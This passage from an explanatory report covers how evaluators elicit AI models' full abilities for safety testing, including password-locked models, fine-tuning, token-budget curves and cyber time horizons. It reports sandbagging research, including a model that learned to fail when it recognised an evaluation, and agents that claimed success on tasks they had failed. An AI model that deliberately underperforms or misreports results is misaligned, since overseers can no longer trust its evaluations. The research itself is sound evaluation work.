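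The self-training result is the most surprising. The model trained on its records of the 33 practice tasks it had solved, and five passes raised its score on test challenges that it had not trained on. After ten passes, it did better on single attempts at the practice tasks but produced less varied solutions, so it gained less from trying again. More effort with one method can therefore lower a score. $A(e)$ never falls, but only because it is defined as the best result from any method within the budget, so an evaluator has to try several methods.

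The 40% improvement was measured for one model of modest ability on one set of fairly easy challenges. An agent that already solved 90% of them could improve by at most 11%. The confidence intervals cover only the variation between attempts at the same 36 challenges, and using a different set would add more.

Even so, the experiment shows a gap in how developers and governments have tested models. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier cyber evaluations, including some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Most allowed repeated attempts, but none included prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least increase the number of attempts and rounds until scores stop rising, and publish evidence that the scores have stopped rising.

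### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

Evaluators of an ordinary model don't know how much ability their methods have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues got round this by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. The share of the ability that a method recovers is

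$$r = \frac{A_{\text{recovered}} - A_{\text{locked}}}{A_{\text{password}} - A_{\text{locked}}}$$

A model that scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 65% after elicitation has an $r$ of 0.75.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations needed little data. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability, and 512 were not much better than 4. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered the ability in the others.

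When demonstrations were poor, adding more of them did not raise performance past a certain limit. Models trained on a weaker model's answers did better than that model, but often stayed far below the ability they showed with the password. This is a problem for testing very capable models, because human experts may be unable to demonstrate what those models can do. Evaluators can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training rewards the good ones. Reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability in these experiments, but it worked badly when the locked model almost never produced a good answer, because there was little to reward.

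Two follow-up papers from 2026 make the choice of method look more complicated. In one of them, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) changed the model's internal activity as it ran, not its parameters. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, and setup took only two to five pairs of examples. It also recovered 99% in a small model that had no password but had learned through reinforcement learning to fail when it recognised an evaluation. The method needs examples of the model performing honestly, which are easy to get when the password is known but may be hard to get from a model that really is hiding something. It failed on models protected by circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal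 processing as it runs.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning did poorly on a password-locked version of Mistral, an open model. Two kinds of fine-tuning reached average accuracies of 28% and 39%, while five worked examples in the prompt reached 58%. On a circuit-broken version of the same model, fine-tuning did better, reaching 55% to 58%, compared with 27% for worked examples. An evaluator who used only one of the two methods would have badly underestimated one of these models and could not have told which from the low score.

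These models probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers usually hid the ability with a short round of fine-tuning, which is fairly easy to reverse. When Greenblatt and colleagues built small models that were locked from the start, recovering the ability took two to four times as much data. They also warn that an ability nobody deliberately trained may be harder to elicit than one a model has just practised. A method that fails on locked models is therefore a poor choice for a safety test, but one that succeeds on them may still fail on other models.

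### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

Everyone knows that a locked model already had the ability, but the developer of an ordinary model can object that heavy fine-tuning created it. With enough expert material, evaluators might get a mediocre model to pass, and the result would then be evidence more about the material than about the model.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, answer by measuring how much the model had to learn. Before training on each example, they record the model's loss on it in bits. They then subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences over all $n$ training examples:

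$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right)$$

The total, called the excess description length, estimates how much generally useful information the model took from the training data. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and end at 0.2. One drops to 0.5 after the first example and to 0.2 after the second, so its total is (2 − 0.2) + (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.1 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, and its total is about 900 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first needed little more than a hint about what to do, while the second had to learn the task.

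*Bits That Count* (2026) applied this measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and several other kinds of task. Models that already had an ability needed orders of magnitude less information to reach a given performance than models that had to learn it, in many cases only a few bits from a single example. Donoway and colleagues report that the information gained per example falls steadily when training reveals an ability, but may rise at first when training teaches one. They also varied prior ability directly in an experiment, where teaching a model multiplication in a different notation beforehand cut the information it later needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

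The measure depends on the training method, and so far it covers only learning from demonstrations, not reinforcement learning. A model that has the ability may still have to learn an unfamiliar answer format, which can make the pattern less clear unless the evaluator scores only the answer itself. A cyber attack or a biology protocol combines many skills, and fine-tuning may reveal some of them while teaching others. An evaluator could not tell from a single total which skills were new.

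The objection is weaker for self-training, because the demonstrations come from the model itself. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the attacker only had to sort 54 practice attempts into successes and failures, which conveys at most 54 bits of information. The agent also got information from the practice files and the output of its tools, but no expert showed it how to solve anything.

Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it doesn't matter to a victim, because an attacker who can afford the data and the GPU-hours can get the ability either way. This is why a test for a model with public weights should include fine-tuning. The distinction still helps to predict who the attackers will be. A few examples are enough to reveal an ability, so almost anyone could do it, while teaching one requires a large set of good examples that few people may have.

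The objection is strongest when a developer wants to know how much danger a new model adds. Evaluators can check this by fine-tuning an older, weaker model on the same data. If the new model improves much more, some of the gain comes from the model itself. If both reach the same level, the data set is the greater hazard, and withholding the new model would do little to reduce the danger.

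## Success as a function of test-time compute

An attacker who can't fine-tune a model or write a better scaffold can still pay for it to work longer. A test with a small token budget may therefore miss an ability that anyone with more money could elicit. Evaluators measure success at every budget up to a high cap and plot the results as a capability curve to find out how much a small budget misses.

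### Building the curve

Evaluators don't need a separate test for each budget. They can run every attempt once, up to the cap, and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by AISI, give each attempt $i$ its own curve:

$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \kappa_i \le t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

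Here $t$ is the token budget, $s_i$ is the best score the attempt reached (1 for a success on a pass-or-fail task), and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The capability curve is the average over all $N$ attempts:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t)$$

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, each capped at 50 million tokens. One succeeds after 400,000 tokens, one after 3 million, one after 20 million, and two fail. The curve of success rate against token budget is at zero until 400,000 tokens, then rises to 20% there, 40% at 3 million, and 60% at 20 million. Evaluators usually plot the budget on a logarithmic axis, so a log-linear relation appears as a straight line.

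This method assumes that a model works the same way under a small token cap as under a large one. A model that knew it had only a million tokens might skip careful reconnaissance and try the quickest attack, so the curve could understate its success at small caps. The curve also can't fall, because a correct answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks.

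### Censored results

Two of the five attempts in the example reached the cap without succeeding. Evaluators know only that the model would have needed more than 50 million tokens in those attempts, if it could have succeeded at all. Statisticians call such results censored. Survival times in medical trials are censored in the same way when patients are still alive at the end, since only a minimum is known. Censoring doesn't distort the curve below the cap, where evaluators know whether each attempt had succeeded yet. But if the curve is still climbing at the cap, its last value is only a lower bound on the success rate with a larger budget.

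Not all failures are caused by a limited token budget. McFadyen and colleagues used a second model to stop a run when three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 39% of the failed attempts with feedback ran out of tokens, and the rest ended in repetition. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, only about 1% ran out. Repetition is better evidence than running out of tokens that the model has reached a limit, though a different scaffold might have helped it make further progress.

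A token cap cuts off long tasks first. For 78 cyber challenges and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete each one with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens grew roughly as human time to the power 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Censored results are therefore most common on the long tasks that most resemble real attacks. A low cap also lowers estimates of how long a task a model can complete.

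### Why repeated attempts give smooth curves

Capability curves for whole benchmarks are often smooth, even though a model either solves a task or doesn't. Repeated attempts are the easiest case to analyse. As in the calculation for zero successes, $k$ independent attempts at a single task with success rate $p$ all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially as $k$ increases. At a success rate of 2%, the model has a 64% chance of solving the task at least once in 50 attempts. With the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, the success curve is S-shaped, and when $p$ is small it rises from 10% to 90% as the number of attempts grows about 22-fold. A harder task has the same curve, shifted to the right. The rise from 10% to 90% takes place between about 5 and 114 attempts at $p$ = 2%, and between about 530 and 11,500 at $p$ = 0.02%.

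A benchmark averages many of these curves. If the success rates of its tasks cover several orders of magnitude, the tasks fall one after another as attempts increase, and the average climbs slowly over a wide range. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) describes the spread with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. A small $\alpha$ puts many tasks close to zero. To get the average failure rate, multiply this density by $(1-p)^k$ and integrate. The multiplication only adds $k$ to the exponent of $(1-p)$, so the result is a ratio of two beta functions:

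$$\text{average failure} = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

The approximation holds for large $k$, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Average failure across tasks therefore falls as a power of the number of attempts, even though failure on each task falls exponentially.

With $\alpha$ = 0.3 and $\beta$ = 1, half the tasks have a success rate below 10%, a quarter below 1% and an eighth below 0.1%. The average success rate for one attempt is 23%. The table compares this benchmark with a single task that has a 23% success rate.

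| Attempts | Failure on one task with p = 23% | Average failure across the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% |
| 100 | below 0.0001% | 22% |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 11% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts, $k$, halves the average failure rate, because nearly all the remaining failures are on tasks whose success rate per attempt is below about $1/k$.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this explanation on 128 mathematics problems that the Pythia family of small language models had attempted many times. With more attempts, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem but as a power law when averaged across problems. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the density of success rates near zero does too. *Don't Let Gains FADE*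 (2026) uses a version of the same theorem to show that average failure falls faster than any power of $k$ if few tasks have tiny success rates.

The same averaging can produce a log-linear curve. If the tasks' per-attempt success rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across six powers of ten, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 17 percentage points over most of that range. The slope therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model, and adding impossible tasks flattens the curve even if the model stays the same. For the same reason, a smooth benchmark curve is not evidence of gradual progress on the one task that matters to an attacker.

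Schaeffer and colleagues predict success at many attempts from results at a few by fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual tasks and calculating the curve from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this gave about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the averaged results on logarithmic axes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to numbers of attempts far beyond those tested. But the prediction depends most on tasks the model has not yet solved, and the evaluator can estimate their success rates only from the assumed shape of the distribution. If some of those rates are exactly zero, the predicted curve will keep rising after the real one levels off.

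One long run also differs from many short ones. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a paper on mathematical proofs, considers a simple forecast that treats each extra block of tokens as a fresh attempt with the same chance of success. This forecast can be wrong because an unfinished run may already contain a good strategy and only need more tokens to carry it out. A run can also make an early mistake and never recover, which makes later blocks less useful than a fresh start. The derivation explains why averaged curves are smooth, but the exponent for long runs has to be measured.

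### Log-linear gains in cyber tests

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, published such measurements for cyber tasks. They ran models released in or before November 2025 on parts of their private test suites. AISI capped each attempt at 50 million tokens, and Irregular capped each at 1,000 turns. Runs this long far exceeded the models' context windows, so the scaffold compressed the earlier history as the run went on.

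AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly log-linearly with the token budget. For around 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the largest budgets than older ones, which tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes.

As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On a log-linear curve, that is about 18 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. To reach 50%, the model would need roughly 650 million tokens, 13 times the larger budget. Evaluators who stop early can therefore underestimate what a model can do, but attackers are also limited because each further gain takes more tokens than the last.

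Individual runs were cheap. An AISI run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average was under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones, with a few close to $100. Repetition raises the total, and at $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,550 for one model. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show that budgets affect success rates but too small to measure those rates precisely, so the curves and any plateaus could move with more data.

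### Cost per success

An attacker may care less about a high success rate than about the cost of each success. Irregular proposed calculating this by dividing the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. The result depends on the token cap for each attempt. Successes are expensive under a very small cap because nearly every attempt fails, while under a very large cap most of the extra tokens go to runs that had already gone wrong.

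Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task. Four succeed after 4, 6, 8 and 10 million tokens, one succeeds after 45 million, and five never do. With a cap of 5 million tokens per attempt, the runs use 49 million tokens for one success. With a cap of 10 million, they use 88 million for four, or 22 million each. With a cap of 50 million, they use 323 million for five, or about 65 million each. Stopping at 10 million and starting again uses the fewest tokens per success.

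AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on subsets of difficult challenges. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the minimum to avoid paying for unproductive tokens. Stopping at the minimum is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can understate the most a model can do. In the example, an evaluator who stopped there would miss the success at 45 million tokens. If no shorter run ever solved that task, the evaluator would have missed a new ability.

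### The same protocol on seven benchmarks

Cyber tasks might have been unusual, so McFadyen and colleagues applied a common protocol to other fields. Their main experiment tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The five benchmarks covered software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also included existing AISI results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges and for five models on The Last Ones.

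Every model in the main experiment had the same scaffold, a large token budget, automatic summaries of earlier work and up to 999 submissions per run. Each model did five runs of each task under each of two conditions. In the first, every submission returned whether the answer was right, or a partial score in the medical benchmark. In the second, it returned only a confirmation that the answer had been saved.

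To describe where a curve flattens, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

$$g = \frac{S(\text{cap})-S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

They counted a curve as flat if $g$ was below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this rule, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million tokens. Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. The other two were the oldest model, which had probably reached the limit of its ability, and Claude Mythos Preview, which levelled off at a high number of steps but did not complete them all.

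The threshold for counting a curve as still rising is low. Each model makes 355 attempts across the 71 challenges, so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to meet it. The rule is useful for finding curves that have clearly stopped rising, but when a curve counts as still rising, the rule doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from a larger budget.

On HealthBench Hard, where a grader marks models' answers to difficult health questions against criteria written by physicians, all six models levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Increasing the budget to 10 million added 0.3 points. But almost no run used that many tokens, so the result doesn't show what ten million tokens of medical reasoning could achieve. At least 99.5% of the runs ended when the model kept repeating its answer. Ten separate short runs did much better than one long run with the same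 total budget, and the share of questions on which at least one answer passed a fixed mark rose from 50% to 78%. The flat curve therefore applies to single long runs, and someone who could pick out the best of ten answers would do better.

### Gains depend on where the count starts

AISI, summarising this work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues report gains of only 1.3 percentage points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. These results are compatible because the gains are measured from different starting budgets. McFadyen and colleagues started from the top of the range used in published tests, which was already 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. They had to estimate these budgets from time and turn limits. The TerminalBench estimate is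 based on a limit of 3.3 hours, although the median task allows only 15 minutes.

AISI's percentages are probably also relative gains, not percentage points. AISI reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, with budgets up to 5 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 11.9 points on the same exam, although they started from 64,000 tokens.

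Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases it covers makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (top of range) | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
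| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's slope is close to that of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. TerminalBench seemed to have little left to gain because the test covered only a short stretch of the curve. These slopes are averages over models that differed a lot, and the FrontierMath figure comes from twelve problems and has a margin of ±11.0 points. For a safety test, the useful starting point for measuring gains is the token budget used for the earlier decision. If a developer cleared a model after testing it with 1 million tokens, the gain beyond 1 million is the part of its ability that the test missed.

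### Reach, reliability and efficiency

When a newer model has a higher curve, it may be solving new tasks, solving the old ones more often, or needing fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these changes using all the benchmarks except The Last Ones, which is a single task.

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its five attempts.
- **Reliability** is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach.
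- **Efficiency** is how few output tokens it needs to solve them.

Reach increased with newer models on all six benchmarks, and on the cyber challenges the increase came mainly from harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, including the cyber challenges, but showed no clear trend on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, so a simple comparison could hide efficiency gains. The overall pattern was the same when the comparison included only tasks that every model could solve.

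Greater reach lets an attacker go after new targets, and greater efficiency makes attacks cheaper. Reliability matters most when a failed attempt would alert the victim. Requiring two successes in five attempts is sensible for tracking progress because it excludes flukes, but it is too strict for finding dangers. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would meet the requirement only 8% of the time, but an attacker could keep trying until the model succeeded. Progress is also uneven across tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

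### Evidence of plateaus

AISI notes that results from METR, a research organisation that grew out of ARC Evals, suggest that gains at high budgets may not continue on all software tasks. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the blogger joelbkr agrees that the gains from a single attempt typically level off with time, but argues that a scaffold could recover the missing gains by launching many shorter attempts.

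Weak models can level off very early. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) raised the step limit from 15 to 100 for small models that operate a computer, and most of them improved little or not at all. Most failures at 15 steps looked censored because the models had run out of steps, but raising the limit mainly changed how they failed. They more often declared success on tasks they had failed.

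In cyber, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) set budgets in dollars. It gave models up to $2.10 per attempt on Cybench, a public set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, and calculated what each would have scored if its runs had stopped at $0.80. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 added 18.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, 10.3 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and only 2.6 for GPT-5.5.

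Much of this difference is a ceiling effect. GPT-5.5 had already solved 91.5% of the challenges for less than $0.80 each, so it had little room to improve. Spending more eliminated about 42% of the failures that remained at $0.80 for Opus 4.8, 43% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 30% for GPT-5.5. A fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gained nothing, but its original runs were capped at about $0.75, so there were no more expensive runs to examine. The researchers rightly warn against concluding that it can't use a larger budget.

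The higher cap also raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's average cost per solved challenge from $1.03 to $1.45. The additional spending came to about $4.60 per additional solution.

Kassianik and colleagues found a much flatter curve for defence. In their second test, the model acts as a security analyst and searches a company's logs to answer 31 questions about simulated attacks. Doubling the spending cap for DeepSeek V4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. The researchers think the agent often spent the extra money on more searches after it had already overlooked the crucial clue.

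The evidence does not yet show that money helps attackers more than defenders. The 95% interval for the change ran from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so a gain as large as the one in AISI's illustration is still possible. A separate limit on the number of messages cut off 14 of the 93 runs at the higher cap, so some of those failures were still censored. The test is also old and public, and GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% from the questions alone, without the logs, which suggests it had seen some of the answers in training.

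### Curves that bend below log-linear

Performance can keep rising with test-time compute but still fall below a straight-line trend. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Agents Slow Down*, using tasks that have no final answer, such as making a program faster or packing shapes more tightly. They ran four coding agents on 14 such tasks for up to 100 million tokens and recorded the best result so far at each point.

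The scores had different units, so Liu and colleagues converted them to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In this system, a difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated result is better. Repeated sampling then has a known slope. If one group contains $n$ independent attempts and another contains $m$, the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of the $n+m$. The odds that it belongs to the first group are therefore $n$ to $m$, a difference of

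$$400\log_{10}\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)$$

Making ten times as many attempts adds 400 points on any task. Several agents gained points faster than this at first, because they could build on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four agents were gaining points more slowly than this in the combined results, so additional tokens would have helped more in a new run.

On one packing problem, the researchers used the bend to decide how to divide a budget of 100 million tokens among runs. The agent's gains fell below the 400-point rate at 38 million tokens, which suggested splitting the budget into three runs. The best of the three beat one long run by 264 points, or about 82% of the time, and beat ten short runs by 355 points. One explanation is that an agent commits early to an approach and keeps refining it, while a fresh run may start with a better one.

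McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a token budget across several runs worked badly when each run got too few tokens. On TerminalBench, ten runs did better than one only when the total budget was at least 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten runs of 1 million tokens than with one run of 10 million. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do therefore need to try several ways of dividing the budget, since an attacker who restarts might still succeed more often after single long runs have plateaued.

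If the curves bent predictably, evaluators could estimate the results of long runs from shorter ones. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, fitted S-shaped curves to the early progress of ten models on 71 long research and engineering tasks. The curves predicted later average scores with a typical error of 2.3 points. However, assuming that scores would stop rising gave an error of only 3.1 points, and the longest prediction reached less than twice as far as the fitted range. These results are weak support for a forecast from 2 million tokens to 50 million.

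An evaluator who saw only the average scores might also wrongly expect every model to keep improving. The averages rose in every interval in all ten task categories, but the share of models still improving on a typical task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last.

### When an attacker would know that an attempt worked

Every curve that counts a correct answer as soon as one appears assumes that someone can recognise it. If only one of 100 attempts succeeds, an attacker who can't tell which one has gained very little. Feedback can help identify the correct answer, and it also guides the model while it works. In an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks, *Interaction Scaling* (2026) found that reasoning alone and choosing the best of several answers both levelled off well below 100%. An agent that tested and revised its program solved nearly all of the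 tasks with 20,000 tokens.

In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, telling the model whether it was right made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro they added 16.0 and 12.7, and on the other three benchmarks feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. Feedback may matter less for programming because a model can often run its code to see whether it works, a check it lacks when answering an obscure academic question.

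McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code, verifying a formal proof or reading the output of a tool. Many steps of a cyber attack have such a check, because the attacker can see whether a stolen password opens the account or an exploit gives control of the machine. But feedback is useful only if the attacker can try again, so it is most realistic for work done in private, such as looking for a vulnerability in a copy of a program.

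Such feedback is much less realistic for biology. Properly checking a laboratory protocol requires an experiment, which takes time and equipment that tokens can't replace. An evaluator who tells a model whether each answer about a protocol is right therefore gives it help that most attackers would lack. Persuasion falls in between, because the target responds at once but may not show whether they have changed their mind. For these fields, the curve without feedback is the better guide to what an unaided attacker could do, and the curve with feedback shows what someone with a fast and accurate way of checking might achieve. AISI's cyber results include only the curve with feedback, because the evaluators told the models whether they had completed the task.

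## Human working time as a scale of difficulty

A capability curve averages over the tasks in a particular benchmark, so evaluators can infer little from a 40% success rate on one benchmark about the success rate on another. They can address this by placing every task on a common scale of difficulty. The most widely used scale is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, on this scale, that it completes with a stated probability. Evaluators can then measure a margin of safety in doublings of the time horizon. For example, a model with a horizon of 30 minutes is four doublings away from an attack that takes a person eight hours.

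### From human times to a doubling time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method at METR. It has five steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths, each with a clear rule for success. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. One asks which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds), and another asks for a large speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours).
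2. Time skilled people on each task. The human time $t$ is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give 60.
3. Run the model several times on each task, and record its successes and failures.
4. Fit a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time.
5. Repeat this for many models, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date.

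The curve in the fourth step is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 94% of 4-minute tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 20% of four-hour tasks and 6% of 16-hour tasks. A curve with $h$ = 60 minutes and $\beta$ = 1 fits all five results, so the 50% horizon is one hour. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

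$$t_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$$

In this case it is 15 minutes. If the best model released eight months later has a 50% horizon of four hours, the horizon has doubled twice, and the doubling time is four months.

The horizon is a length of human work, not the time the model takes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that it is also not the time the model can work unattended. An 80% horizon is closer to what someone who depends on the model would want to know, while an attacker who can retry in private may be satisfied with a success rate of 50% or much less. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%.

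On METR's software tasks, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon at once.

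### Horizons for cyber tasks

AISI applied the method to its capture-the-flag challenges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). With a simple scaffold and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for models since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by almost 3 and the second by almost 6. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

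The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. This shows that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model used to fit it. Predicting the next models is a harder test, and the trend did not predict them correctly. AISI describes the exponential curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. From METR's data, AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software since late 2024, also at 80% success.

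AISI's two cyber ranges are longer tasks that simulate small company networks. AISI leaves them out of the horizon calculation because two tasks are too few to fit a curve. A newer version of Mythos Preview took over one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version and GPT-5.5 each did so in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, that difference could be due to chance. The newer version was also the first model to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

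Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, separately studied offensive cyber capabilities on 291 tasks. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, its founder, Peters, describes the work as an extension of METR's method grounded in a study with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. With 2 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached horizons of about three hours. Open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, so at the recent doubling rate their horizon was about half as long.

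*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) had already applied the method to five existing benchmarks, using estimated human times that were less reliable. It found that the horizon doubled about every five months but was only 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025. At that rate, the horizon would have reached only about half an hour after a year. Less than a year later, the Lyptus study reported a horizon of three hours, so most of the increase must have come from differences in tasks, human times and test conditions.

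Peters had agreed, in reply to a reader, that the human times in Cybench were less comparable with other completion times. He had used them to estimate many of those other times, and thought this could help explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), Peters argues that horizons are valuable because policymakers understand them. A policymaker can easily grasp that a model succeeds half the time at an attack that takes a person 6 minutes. But a figure in minutes also sounds like a physical measurement, and this one changed by a factor of about five or more for reasons other than better models.

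### The token budget changes the trend

A small token budget lowers horizons because it cuts off long tasks first. AISI reported in July 2026 that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, the same increase raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. These gains work out to horizons about 4.5, 4 and 6 times as long for each tenfold increase in tokens.

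The larger budget also makes the past year's trend about 60% steeper. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

| Estimate for cyber tasks | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
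| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024, 2.5 million tokens | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026, past year's models, 2.5 million tokens | 80% | 2.2 to 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026, past year's models, 50 million tokens | 80% | 1.3 to 1.6 months |

AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 4.7 months in February to between 2.2 and 3 months in July, although it used the same budget and success rate both times. The July estimate covers a shorter period and includes newer models, which changed the result at least as much as the larger token budget did.

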